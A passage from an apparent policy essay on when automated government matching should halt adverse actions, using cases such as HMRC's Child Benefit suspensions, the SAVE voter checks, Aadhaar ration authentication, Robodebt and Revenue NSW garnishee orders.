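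The exceptions are wide. The Act doesn't count software that only confirms a claimed identity, such as a passport gate, as remote identification. The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the fields where public bodies are most likely to search for faces. The article doesn't cover searches by name, like the one that caught Dora.

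The Act as passed in 2024 applied this duty from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest. The original date therefore does not prove that any agency has to comply yet. The 2024 text also gave AI components of the EU's existing border databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

### The search of foreign students' records

In spring 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the names of just under 1.3 million foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a national police database. Andre Watson, a senior official, described the search at a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The search produced more than 16,000 hits. Staff then checked whether each hit referred to the student it was matched with, and sorted the hits by charge and outcome.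 They sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department.

*Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, attributes the drop to the removal of false matches. If that explains most of the drop, around 60% of the original hits identified the wrong person, although staff may have excluded some when they sorted the hits by charge.

DHS then terminated students' entries in SEVIS, the database that universities and immigration officers use to see whether a student is in good standing. It completed a further identity check only afterwards and found 23 false matches, or about one in 280 if staff rechecked all 6,400 names. The first check had evidently removed nearly all the false matches, but DHS terminated the records of the remaining 23 students because of someone else's contact with the police.

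For most of the others, the agency had identified the right person but had a poor reason to act. The police database includes missing persons and people who were never charged. Akshar Patel, the plaintiff, was in it because of a dismissed reckless driving citation, which he had already disclosed to the government. Officials sent his name to the State Department in a batch of 735. The department replied within a day, and 15 minutes later a DHS official ordered termination for everyone in the batch. A stop condition for uncertain identity would have protected the 23 but not Patel.

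The government's lawyer said that Patel had remained lawfully in the country throughout and that a terminated record was only a red flag for investigators. But the reason entered on Patel's record began with "failure to maintain status". The judge suggested that DHS could have written to the universities instead. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump* summarises a related case in which a California court found that universities treated termination as loss of lawful status and that students lost permission to work. A halt rule therefore has to cover any change to a record that other people will act on, whatever the agency calls it.

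Michigan Public (2025) reported that on 25 April, after students had filed nearly a hundred lawsuits, a government lawyer announced that the records would be restored. In May the California court issued an injunction, partly because restoring a record later could not undo the disruption to someone's studies or job. After revisions in November 2025, the injunction still barred officials from reversing the restorations.

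### Citizens whom SAVE could not confirm

The SAVE database shows the opposite error. The federal government created it in the 1980s to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In May 2025 DHS, which now runs it, linked SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload entire voter rolls. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) that the system compares each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number with the Social Security file, then reads the citizenship code.

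A Social Security file often identifies the right person but has an outdated citizenship code. Immigrants commonly get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and they don't have to report the change until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. DHS may hold the naturalisation record, but SAVE usually needs an immigration number to find it, and election offices rarely have one. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms this is a missed match, because the government has two records of one person and fails to join them. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) describes Anthony Nel, a Texan who got a letter giving him 30 days to prove his citizenship, although he had been a citizen for more than a decade and held an American passport.

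Results from several places show how much the error rate varies. The statewide Texas share comes from Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the Arizona figures from Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), and the rest from an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026).

| Place | Voters flagged | Errors found | What officials did or ordered before confirming the flag |
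|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 | About 20% were citizens | Removal if no proof arrived within 30 days |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 fewer on the corrected list | A temporary bar on voting |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens | A temporary bar on voting |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 207 | At least 52 of the first 60 investigated were citizens | No postal ballot, and only a provisional vote in person |

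Texas checked more than 18 million voters and wrongly flagged about 545 of them, or one in 33,000. That is a low error rate across all voters, but a clerk deciding whether to strike off a flagged voter needs to know that one in five of the people flagged was a citizen.

The federal government denies that SAVE is to blame. In its application to the US Supreme Court, *U.S. Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the Department of Justice argued that SAVE never reports that someone is not a citizen, only that it cannot confirm citizenship, and that the state decides what to do. The standard agreement requires further verification, then notice and a hearing or similar process before removal, much as the 1988 matching law does for federal benefits. The department added that the update lets SAVE confirm more citizens than before.

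The argument has some force, since states differed on whether flagged voters could vote during the checks. Missouri told counties to bar flagged voters while it checked, although the city of St. Louis took legal advice and refused. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 people two days before early voting began, but its election board confirmed that citizens could vote while it resolved the queries. Human Rights Watch still worried that the vague letters would deter people from voting.

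But DHS treats its results as more than gaps in the data. The Washington Times (2026) found that the department had referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators. Clerks could often have found the missing record themselves. In Potter County, Texas, three of the nine flagged voters had already given proof of citizenship to the state's driving licence office. The Texas secretary of state did not check those files before sending out the lists or tell counties to check them.

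In June 2026 the district court set aside the expanded SAVE system, mainly because the system broke laws on privacy and Social Security data. The US Supreme Court let it resume in September while the case continued. Neither decision established how often SAVE is wrong.

### When a fingerprint fails in India

A wrong flag from SAVE threatens a voter's existing registration. Aadhaar, India's digital identity programme, can stop people from collecting their food. A customer at a subsidised ration shop gives an Aadhaar number and puts a finger on a scanner, and the system compares the print with the one stored under that number. Because the system checks only one record, the main risk is that it rejects a genuine customer's print, rather than matching it by chance to a stranger's.

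In *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi*, Singh and Chhatre (2018) counted 19,482 active ration cards that failed authentication in March 2018, or 1.3% of the total. Fingerprint checks failed 0.5% of the time, iris scans 2%, and passwords sent to a customer's phone 18%, which makes passwords a bad fallback for people whose fingerprints don't scan.

Biometric mismatch caused about 92% of authentication failures in Andhra Pradesh, according to the Indian School of Business' *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh*. The error reports didn't show whether the cause was a dirty scanner, a badly placed finger or a poor image. The cause affects whether trying again is likely to help. If a clean finger fails one time in ten and each attempt is independent, it will fail five times in a row once in 100,000 cases, whereas a worn finger may fail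 all five times every month.

India has generous rules for people whose authentication fails. In March 2026 the government told parliament that the Aadhaar Act forbids denying benefits to an eligible person because authentication failed, and that such people get another way to identify themselves (Press Information Bureau, 2026). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology says a circular on handling exceptions went to all ministries and state governments in October 2017.

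The exception procedure for failed biometric scans is weakest at the counter, where staff must decide whether to use it. UIDAI's *API Error Handling*, technical guidance from the authority that runs Aadhaar, recommends the procedure after repeated failures "if the resident is genuine". The scanner has not established this, so the person behind the counter needs another way to decide, and a reason not to send the resident home. The Wire reported that a woman named Oram, who said "The machine does not recognise me," went without rations and a pension for the last 16 months of her life after her biometric authentication failed.

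### Whether halting helps impostors

If a failed scan still gets a customer her rice, an impostor can fail the scan on purpose. Similarly, someone drawing benefits under two names has a strong reason to keep the records uncertain if payments continue while identity is in doubt. This objection is serious because agencies do face fraud. A 2015 study cited by Biometric Update estimated that about 40% of Indian ration benefits were lost to corruption.

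But much of that loss may be unrelated to customers' identities. The same article describes a study of 100 ration cards in one village, where households received about a third of their grain while the dealer recorded the full amount. A fingerprint can confirm that a customer came to the shop, but not how much grain she took home.

Dealers can also abuse exceptions by recording failed scans for customers who never came and selling the grain. Each exception therefore needs evidence, such as a photograph, a signature and the name of whoever approved it, and inspectors should visit a random sample of the households. With these checks, dealers can be held accountable later without delaying the customer's grain.

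The strength of the objection also depends on the transaction. When a benefit is already being paid, the agency has accepted the claimant's identity at least once and can keep investigating while it pays. A new claim from someone with no confirmed identity is riskier, because a gang can submit hundreds of them. The agency can reasonably hold back a large first payment on such a claim, as long as it offers another way to prove identity and decides by a deadline. If someone calls claiming to be Dora and asks to send her benefit to a new bank account, halting the change when the caller's identity is in doubt protects her. The agency should keep paying the old account until it has confirmed the request.

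Halting can also leave ineligible people on the voter rolls. In Denton County, Texas, 14 of the 84 voters SAVE flagged had marked on their registration forms that they weren't citizens, and staff had registered them by mistake. A clerk can find such a form in the office and act on it without first making the other 70 voters prove anything.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people fail a scan and 20 of them are impostors. Refusing everyone stops the 20 impostors but also turns away 980 people with a right to the food. A second check that accepts all the genuine customers and catches half the impostors would let 10 impostors through and wrongly turn away nobody. If 600 of the 1,000 were impostors, the same check would let 300 through, and the agency would want a tougher one. The case for the second check therefore depends on how many of the people who fail the scan are impostors, a figure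 that agencies seldom publish.

### The missing error rates

The federal government had not released an error rate for SAVE when the case reached the US Supreme Court, according to the League of Women Voters and its co-plaintiffs. Florida's secretary of state did not tell PolitiFact how many citizens the tool had wrongly flagged there. DHS reports 98% accuracy in 2025, but only for the cases that its staff checked by hand. That figure excludes voters whom the automatic search failed to confirm and did not refer to staff.

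Agencies should start by publishing how many records they compared, how many they flagged and how many flags were wrong, with unresolved cases listed separately. In Denton County, 12 of the 84 flagged voters proved that they were citizens and 14 had said that they weren't. The other 58 are unknown, so the error rate could be anywhere from 14% to 83%. Fully checking a random sample of flags would narrow that range. Even simple counts can differ. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the 97 people flagged in Travis County had already proved their citizenship to the state, while the county later put the number at 65, according to The Washington Times.

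An agency should measure false matches and missed matches separately, because reducing one can increase the other. It can measure missed matches by running the software on records known to belong to the same person and counting how many the software fails to join. It should also publish both rates by group, including naturalised citizens, people with common surnames and manual workers with worn fingerprints.

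For every halted case, the agency should also record what the official found and how long the person went without a payment, a ration or a vote. These records would supply the missing figure for the share of impostors. If nearly all the flags in a random sample were correct, in every group, the agency would have a reasonable case for acting on them within days. If Maricopa County's 52 errors in 60 are typical, a flag justifies only checking the files.

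## Contested data and unanswered letters

In Dora's original case, the agency has identified her correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from her booking. She can dispute it, or she may say nothing because the letter went to an old address or looked like a scam. Several countries have laws that halt the action when someone objects, but these do little for someone who doesn't reply.

### Rules that let an objection halt the action

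Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who contests the accuracy of data about her can demand that the organisation restrict its use of the data for as long as it needs to check it. In the meantime, the organisation may store the data but do little else with it unless she agrees. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction, and Article 19 normally requires it to tell any other body to which it passed the data about the restriction. If Dora's agency restricted its use of the travel record, it would have no evidence left to justify suspending her benefit.

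The right is weaker in practice. Dora can use it only once she knows about the record, and a program that suspends payments overnight will have stopped hers by then. The agency has a month to respond to her request and can take two more if the request is complex. It can also reply that the record is accurate, since she did book the flight, so she would have to contest the conclusion that she has left. Even then, Article 18 lets an organisation keep using contested data for legal claims, to protect other people's rights or for an important public interest. British law adds an exemption where the restriction would make it harder to detect crime or collect tax.

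Germany's social code limits the right further. If an authority can't establish whether contested data is correct, it may keep using the data for its social tasks, as long as it attaches a note about the dispute. The halt therefore lasts while officials check the data but ends if they can't resolve the dispute, when a claimant probably needs it most.

An appeal can offer stronger protection. Germany's code of administrative court procedure normally bars an authority from enforcing a decision once someone formally objects to it or sues to overturn it, until the dispute is over. The person doesn't have to show that they are likely to win. But the rule has exceptions for taxes and urgent police orders, and an authority can order immediate enforcement if it gives written reasons. Other statutes remove this protection for many benefits. If an office withdraws a jobseeker's basic income support,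 her objection doesn't keep the payments going during the dispute, though it does halt a demand for repayment.

German child benefit, which mostly falls under income tax law, has a rule for almost exactly Dora's situation. The office may provisionally stop paying if it learns of facts that end a parent's entitlement. If the information came from someone other than the parent, the office must tell her the reasons and let her respond. If it hasn't formally changed its decision within two months, it must pay her everything it withheld.

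American tax law delays collection for people who object in time. The Internal Revenue Service must give notice at least 30 days before it first levies someone's property, for example by taking wages or money in a bank account. If the taxpayer requests a hearing within those 30 days, the levy generally has to wait until the hearing and any court appeal are over. The time limit for collecting the debt is paused too, so a taxpayer gains little by stalling. Someone who misses the 30 days can still get a hearing by asking within a year, but the levy no longer has to wait. The Social Security Administration likewise holds off recovering an overpayment if the person asks it within 30 days to reconsider or waive the debt.

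These rules protect people from having to repay money more reliably than they protect benefits people are already receiving. They also depend on someone opening a letter and answering it within a few weeks. HMRC's Child Benefit exercise is the best-documented recent case of what happens to people who don't reply.

### HMRC's pilot

HMRC began carefully, with a pilot. In 2024 it sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared from airline data to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Staff removed 79 of them for reasons such as a claimant's death. Experienced compliance officers then removed another 527 who still had a job in Britain. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once and asked for proof of residence. It also invited them to telephone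 interviews, but dropped the interviews during the pilot because so few people took part.

HMRC eventually found 61% of the 3,656 people ineligible, compared with about half in its other Child Benefit enquiries. In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament in November 2025, the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2025) said that 933 had proved eligible, which left nearly three quarters ineligible. The National Audit Office later counted 1,411 eligible people in the same group, so HMRC had apparently reversed about 18% of the adverse findings behind the minister's figure. Appeals probably account for most of the reversals, since The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that around 14% of adverse findings were overturned on appeal.

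The pilot also contained a warning about Northern Ireland, where many people fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, which the Home Office's data doesn't cover. *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, published by The Detail, reports that the travel data flagged 129 families there, of whom only 28 had left. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told MPs the pilot had probably included too few Northern Irish cases to reveal the problem. This is hard to accept, because the sample was large enough to reveal it to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately. The error rate among the 129 families was 78%, with a margin of about seven percentage points either way, while the rate for the whole pilot, including people cleared by the payroll check,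 was 46%.

### How the safeguards fell away

HMRC had planned to use tax credits staff, who were familiar with compliance work, for the national rollout, but they weren't available in time, so it used temporary staff. At a workshop in May 2025, officials moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after a claimant's payments would already have stopped, because HMRC considered it too complicated for inexperienced people to do at the start. Tomlinson told Parliament that the check had been "inadvertently omitted", but the National Audit Office's account shows that staff chose to move it, without a formal risk assessment or enough senior scrutiny. Before the rollout, HMRC had assessed the risk of wrongly stopping payments as "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

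The second change, which HMRC had not planned, was that the Home Office's matching covered five years of travel instead of one. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants matched looked much the same as in the pilot. Parents received letters about holidays they had taken up to three years earlier, and some of the absences dated from before the child was born.

The third change made it harder to reply. Anyone whose trip was to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, now received a form with 73 questions instead of the pilot's 14. HMRC hadn't tested the longer form, which asked for documents such as payslips and letters from the child's school and the family doctor.

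HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, up to mid-September, and then sped up. It realised around mid-October that it had to act, but in the week beginning 20 October it opened 5,240 more enquiries, the most in any week of the exercise. By the time it stopped at the end of the month, it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

A programme-level stop after the slow start, before HMRC sped up, would have limited the damage. HMRC eventually ran a simplified payroll check on everyone, which cleared 5,327 people, or 22%. If the first 2,000 cases were similar, the same check in September would have cleared about 450 of them and shown that something was wrong before HMRC suspended the other 21,800.

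HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had used no automated decision-making, because a member of staff made each suspension. But the procedure was to suspend payment whenever an enquiry opened, so staff did roughly what the program did to Dora. A stop condition that covered only suspensions by software would have missed all 23,794. The rule should bar both people and programs from suspending a benefit because of an unconfirmed travel record.

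After HMRC stopped, it acted fairly quickly. It reinstated the people cleared by the payroll check by mid-November, let others confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and gave claimants another four weeks to respond. By the end of December it had closed the cases of 93% of the people it eventually found eligible. It has paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

### Why the ineligible share rose from 8% to 41%

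Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, gave MPs these figures in a letter of 2 September. They are rounded, and the percentages are HMRC's own.

| End of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
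| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

In January and February, HMRC closed about 9,500 cases and found nine in ten of them, some 8,600, ineligible. Hardly any of the cases closed in December had been found ineligible.

Part of the reason is the order in which cases closed. HMRC could clear someone with a British job from its own records, and someone at home could telephone. It had no equally quick way to confirm that someone had emigrated. The 8% therefore came from the easiest cases and was not a sensible forecast for the rest. Some newspapers and MPs were wrong to use the early figures to suggest that almost nobody had emigrated.

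HMRC also corrected its data. In January Marks had told MPs that 17,048 people had their payments back by the end of December, but the table gives 12,800 confirmed eligible. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), he explained that the earlier count had wrongly included cases that HMRC assessed but never opened. This makes the January figures unreliable, but the correction can't explain the rise in the table, because the table also uses lower figures for the earlier months.

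The remaining possible explanation for the jump in adverse findings is that claimants didn't reply. Under its procedure, HMRC ended the benefit of any claimant who didn't answer in time, and it then presumably counted the case as ineligible. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* promised that by the end of November HMRC would write to everyone who hadn't been in touch and give them four more weeks. The timing fits, because those weeks ran out around the end of December, just before the jump. On 16 December Tomlinson said that in the 7,781 cases then open, the customer had not yet provided evidence. In January, Dunton reports, Marks told MPs that people in the 5,600 open cases had not responded to letters, calls or other contact and were deemed to have left the country.

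These statements allow a rough estimate if we assume that the 5,600 people were among the 10,000 whose cases the corrected table shows as open at the end of December. By the end of February, HMRC had confirmed only about 900 more people as eligible and had 500 cases open. At least 4,200 of the 5,600 must then have ended up as ineligible, about half of the increase. If most of the others with open cases hadn't replied either, failure to reply could account for nearly all of the increase.

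But the estimate counts people who hadn't replied by early January, and some of them may have answered later and admitted they had moved. HMRC could settle this by publishing how many of the 9,300 never replied, but it hasn't. In January 2026 Tomlinson said HMRC held no breakdown of the kinds of error and fraud among people it found non-compliant. When an MP asked in February what had become of the open cases, Tomlinson answered only that HMRC was still checking the data. People whose claims were ended because they didn't reply are probably the main reason for the rise, but the published figures don't prove it.

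They also don't show that HMRC was wrong about these people. The 39% combines claimants who had demonstrably left with claimants who were never heard from, so the true share who had left depends heavily on how many of the second group were still at home. If 8,000 of the 9,300 never replied and all of them had emigrated, the true share is 39%. If 18% of the 8,000 were at home, the proportion HMRC seems to have reversed in the pilot, the share falls to 33%. If half were at home, it is 22%.

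Reversals since February have reduced the number found ineligible by only about 300, or 3%. That could mean nearly all the people found ineligible really had left, or that people who don't answer letters don't appeal either.

### What changed at the restart

HMRC began opening enquiries again in March 2026. A claimant now gets a further month before HMRC decides whether she is entitled, in addition to the month's notice before her payment stops. HMRC has moved the payroll check back to the start of the process. The Home Office's matching includes ferries and Channel Tunnel trains as well as flights. HMRC removes cases in which the child was born after the absence. The first form has at most 18 questions.

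At first HMRC opened no more than 50 enquiries a week, then 100 a week from the second half of April, and a separate team checked every case. HMRC would increase the numbers when it was "confident in its processes", which is a vague condition. At the 50 and 100 rates, it would have opened about 1,400 enquiries by the end of June. Marks reports almost 4,100 by 27 July, so unless HMRC raised the limit before July, it opened roughly 2,700 that month.

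It had closed about 650 of the 4,100 cases and found almost half of those 650 ineligible. Marks rightly takes this as evidence that the exercise still finds many ineligible claims. But it is too early to compare this share with the 39% from the first rollout, because the 650 are again the cases that happened to close first.

HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it once forecast, and one proposal for making up the difference is to look further back in people's travel history. HMRC would do this deliberately this time, with safeguards against investigating absences from before the award or investigating the same person twice for the same risk, but parents will still find old trips harder to document.

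Since the restart, many people no longer get a letter and the rest have more time to reply, but HMRC treats those who don't reply much as before. A claimant who misses the first letter still loses her payment, and if she misses the second, HMRC ends the benefit and works out how much she owes. At current rates, a parent of two whom HMRC treats as having left three years ago would owe about £7,000.

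### Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how an unanswered letter can lead to a debt based on a weak inference. The government compared the fortnightly income people had declared while on benefits with the annual income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for work done years earlier. If they didn't reply or no longer had their payslips, the system divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

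Take a man who earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, and then loses his job and claims a benefit for the other half. The average is $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is $560 and falls by 60 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the system concludes that he should have received only $20 a fortnight. It raises a debt of $540 for each of 13 fortnights, or $7,020, although he earned nothing in any of them and declared his income correctly. (The figures are invented.)

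In November 2019, the Australian government conceded in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case that the averaged income used to calculate her debt could not establish that she owed it. A later judgment found that the government had unlawfully asserted about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. Before Robodebt, officials who found a discrepancy would often ask the employer for details. The scheme made recipients get those details themselves and treated a failure to do so as confirmation of the average.

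Michigan's unemployment agency had made much the same mistake a few years earlier with a system called MiDAS. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks for which she claimed benefits. The agency sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when her claim ended, and gave her ten days to answer. If she didn't, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case.

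Fraud carried a penalty of four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the agency could collect the money from her wages or tax refund. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement between 2013 and 2015, and concluded that 93% were wrong.

Silence is especially poor evidence of fraud because fraud depends on what someone knew or intended, and an unread message is evidence of neither. Silence is better evidence that someone has moved away, so HMRC's inference was more reasonable than Michigan's. But in all three cases, an official could have tested the inference without hearing from the claimant. A payslip from the employer would have shown that the average was wrong, and HMRC used its own payroll records to clear more than 5,000 people who might otherwise have had to fill in a form.

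### Replies that nobody had processed

In 2026, some people in New Zealand had their benefits suspended for not replying to the Ministry of Social Development when their replies were waiting to be processed, the Otago Daily Times reported. A law passed under urgency the year before required certain beneficiaries to reconfirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks, and the ministry used an automated system to notify them. The ministry had expected more of them to reply online. According to the newspaper, so many sent paper forms that staff fell behind.

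The minister, Louise Upston, was asked in Parliament whether the delays had led to benefits being cut, and eventually said, "Possibly." The ministry has since apologised and repaid the money. It couldn't say how many people had gone without benefits or for how long, because the information was spread across individual files.

An agency can avoid this error completely. If its staff are three weeks behind with the post, it doesn't know who has replied in the past three weeks, and it shouldn't suspend anybody for silence until they catch up. The software can enforce this by finding the date of the oldest unprocessed reply and not yet counting any claimant whose deadline fell after it as silent. The agency should also log each reply when it arrives, even if nobody will read it for a month. Delays in outgoing post matter too. One advice group told HMRC that HMRC's letters can take weeks to reach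 people, so a month's notice may in practice be a fortnight.

### People who have left do not answer either

If payments always continue when a letter goes unanswered, people who are no longer entitled to them have little reason to respond, and an agency could pay them for years. Someone who has moved to Spain, for example, won't answer a letter sent to her old flat in Leeds. Any workable rule has to let an agency eventually stop paying someone it can't find.

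The chance that someone who doesn't reply to a letter has emigrated depends on how many of the people written to have emigrated. In an invented example, an agency writes to 1,000 people on a benefit, half of whom have emigrated, and stops paying anyone who doesn't reply. Nine in ten of the emigrants don't reply, and neither do two in ten of the residents. That makes 450 silent emigrants and 100 silent residents, so 82% of those who don't reply have emigrated. If only 100 of the 1,000 had emigrated, there would be 90 silent emigrants and 180 silent residents, and two thirds of the people who lost their benefit would still be residents.

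Silence is also stronger evidence of emigration after the money has stopped. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire who got a letter claiming that she had moved to Spain. She had no passport and thought the letter was a scam. She contacted HMRC only when her payment didn't arrive, and had her benefit back a week later. Most parents in her position would do the same. If only 4% of the people who haven't left stay silent after their payments stop and a second letter arrives, 96% of those still silent have emigrated in the example where half have left, and 71% in the example where a tenth have left.

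The best argument for HMRC's handling of the open cases is that by February these families had been without the money for at least three months, and HMRC had written to them more than once. It would be surprising if most of them were still living in Britain, but some could well be. A family may have moved house, a mother may be in hospital or have fled a violent partner, and someone faced with 73 questions may give up £27 a week rather than answer them. The reversals in the pilot suggest that there are a number of such people.

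HMRC could estimate how many of the people whose benefit it ended without a reply were still in the UK by tracing a random sample of, say, 400. Officials could ask the local authority whether the child is on a school roll, look for recent medical appointments if the law permits, visit the address, and check with the authorities in the country where the family supposedly went. If 60 of the 400 were still in the UK, the rate would be 15%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Among 8,000 claimants who did not reply, that would be between about 900 and 1,500 families.

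Evidence that is easier to gather may already exist. HMRC could count how many of the people whose Child Benefit it ended later claimed again from a British address, and check when they had been in the country. During the first months of the restart, it followed up its letters with calls and texts, so it could also compare people who did not reply to the letter but answered the phone with people it never reached. The Public Accounts Committee, which took evidence on the exercise in the summer of 2026 for its inquiry *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), would be well placed to ask for both figures.

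### What should happen when a deadline passes

Before any deadline matters, the agency should look for a second source that could prove the first one wrong. The second source has to be independent, so that one mistake can't affect both. For example, the lack of a return flight record doesn't confirm an outbound booking, because both come from the same passenger data, and anyone who came home by ferry would also have no return flight on record.

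Payroll data is independent, but it can only clear people, not confirm that they have left. A current British job is good evidence that Dora is at home, but the lack of one means little if she is self-employed or lives on benefits. The Detail reports that these two groups make up most cases. HMRC has looked at border entry records, tax returns, other departments' benefit data and credit reference files, and told the National Audit Office that it had not yet found another source that reliably improves its assessment. Until it does, it will have to rely on replies for many claimants, so the quality of its letters matters. One adviser suggested that HMRC simply ask people whether they had made the trip, which Dora could answer in a minute.

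If a recipient disputes the record, her benefit should continue until an official has checked what she says. The American tax rule offers a sensible way to discourage stalling, because it pauses the government's deadline for collecting while the dispute lasts. The agency can also recover the money paid in the meantime if she lied.

If she doesn't reply, the rule given for her case at the start allows her 30 more days while an official tries to reach her another way. If the family has two children and has emigrated, paying for those days costs about £193. After that, the official may reasonably suspend the payment if nobody has answered by post or phone, the letters weren't returned, and a search of other records has found no sign of the family. The official is still guessing that they have left, so the payment should resume, with arrears, as soon as she gets in touch and confirms that she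 is at home. HMRC's expedited process worked like this in late 2025. It may have paid a few people who had left, but it restored payments to most of the eligible people before Christmas.

The agency needs stronger evidence to claim a debt than to suspend a payment. Suspension limits its losses from now on, but when it demands repayment of three years' benefit, it is asserting that the claimant was abroad for three years. Her failure to answer a letter this autumn is very weak evidence of where she lived in 2023. The agency should have to confirm the dates from another source before it sends a bill. It should also record "no reply" as a separate outcome, because filing these cases under "ineligible" would distort both its error rate and any model it trains on the results.

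The agency needs a deadline too, because Dora can do nothing more once she has sent in her evidence, and any further delay is the agency's doing. Germany limits provisional stops to two months, after which the office must pay what it withheld. A program could apply such a limit automatically by restoring the payment on day 61 unless an official has made a decision and recorded the evidence for it.

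## People at greater risk of harm

An agency's action can do serious damage even when it has the right person and sound evidence. Suppose Dora owes £400 in parking fines and doesn't dispute them. She has £430 in the bank, and her rent is due on Friday. If a program takes the £400 tonight, she can't pay the rent. The agency couldn't have learned this from the record of her fines. A stop condition for this kind of harm needs either more information about the person or a limit that works without it.

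### Whom a halt rule should protect

Laws tend to define vulnerable people with a list. *Annexure A* (2021), a case study by the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about state agencies in New South Wales, takes its list from the state's law on fines. The list includes people who are homeless or in acute economic hardship, and people with a mental illness, an intellectual disability or cognitive impairment, or a serious addiction.

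Such a list is a poor guide to who will suffer from a particular action. A woman with a well-managed mental illness and A$40,000 in savings is on the list, but losing A$400 will hardly affect her. A healthy man with A$430 and rent to pay may not be on the list before the agency takes his money, but losing it could make him vulnerable. The Tasmanian Times quotes a federal ombudsman's warning that people may become vulnerable "because of the debt raising and recovery process itself".

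A halt rule needs to define "greater risk" in terms of the action being taken. A person is at greater risk if the action would probably leave her without food, housing, medicine or care, or if she can't respond to it in time. An agency can try to protect such people by marking their files, using a model to predict who they are, or setting a floor, which is a limit that applies to everyone.

| Design | What the agency must know beforehand | Whom it misses |
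|---|---|---|
| Marker on the file | The person's circumstances, which staff have recorded | People who never told anyone, or whose marker has expired |
| Predictive model | Enough about past cases to guess | People unlike those whom staff identified before |
| Universal floor | Nothing about the person | People who need more than the floor leaves them |

### Revenue NSW's garnishee orders

Revenue NSW, which collects taxes and fines for New South Wales, has used both a floor and a model. Since 1998 it has been able to issue garnishee orders, which require a third party, such as a bank, to hand over a debtor's money. Staff once issued them by hand, but from January 2016 a program selected the debtors and sent the orders to the four largest banks each night.

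The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010–11 to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19. The 2018–19 orders covered only about 237,500 people, because the agency often didn't know where someone banked and tried one bank after another.

Before an order, a debtor had normally received at least three notices about the fine and, where possible, had restrictions placed on their driving licence or car registration. But Revenue NSW gave no notice of the order itself, before or after. Many complainants accepted that they owed the money, but they had found out about the order at a supermarket till or when they couldn't buy a ticket home. Some had lost their whole balance. The agency's first remedy was an A$100 refund for anyone who reported hardship, and some people said staff had told them to borrow from their families.

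The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reached different conclusions about the system's lawfulness in different periods:

| Period | How Revenue NSW issued orders for fines | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | The program issued them without anyone's approval | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | An official approved each day's list from a summary | Wrong, because the system was defective, but not shown to be unlawful |
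| Since May 2022 | An official confirms the legal grounds on a fuller summary | Revenue NSW may reasonably rely on advice that this is lawful |

The law lets the agency make an order only if an authorised person is satisfied that the conditions are met. In the first period, nobody considered them. In the second, an official looked at a page of red and green lights covering everyone on the list, which had 7,386 people on one day in March 2020. The lights were based on rules the program had already applied, so they were almost always green. The NSW Ombudsman had no direct evidence that officials had approved the lists without thinking, so it did not find these orders unlawful. The findings were much the same for other state debts, such as unpaid ambulance bills, for which the agency stopped using the system in 2020.

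All of this concerns who made the decision. A properly authorised order can empty an account just as thoroughly as an unlawful one.

### What a minimum balance protects

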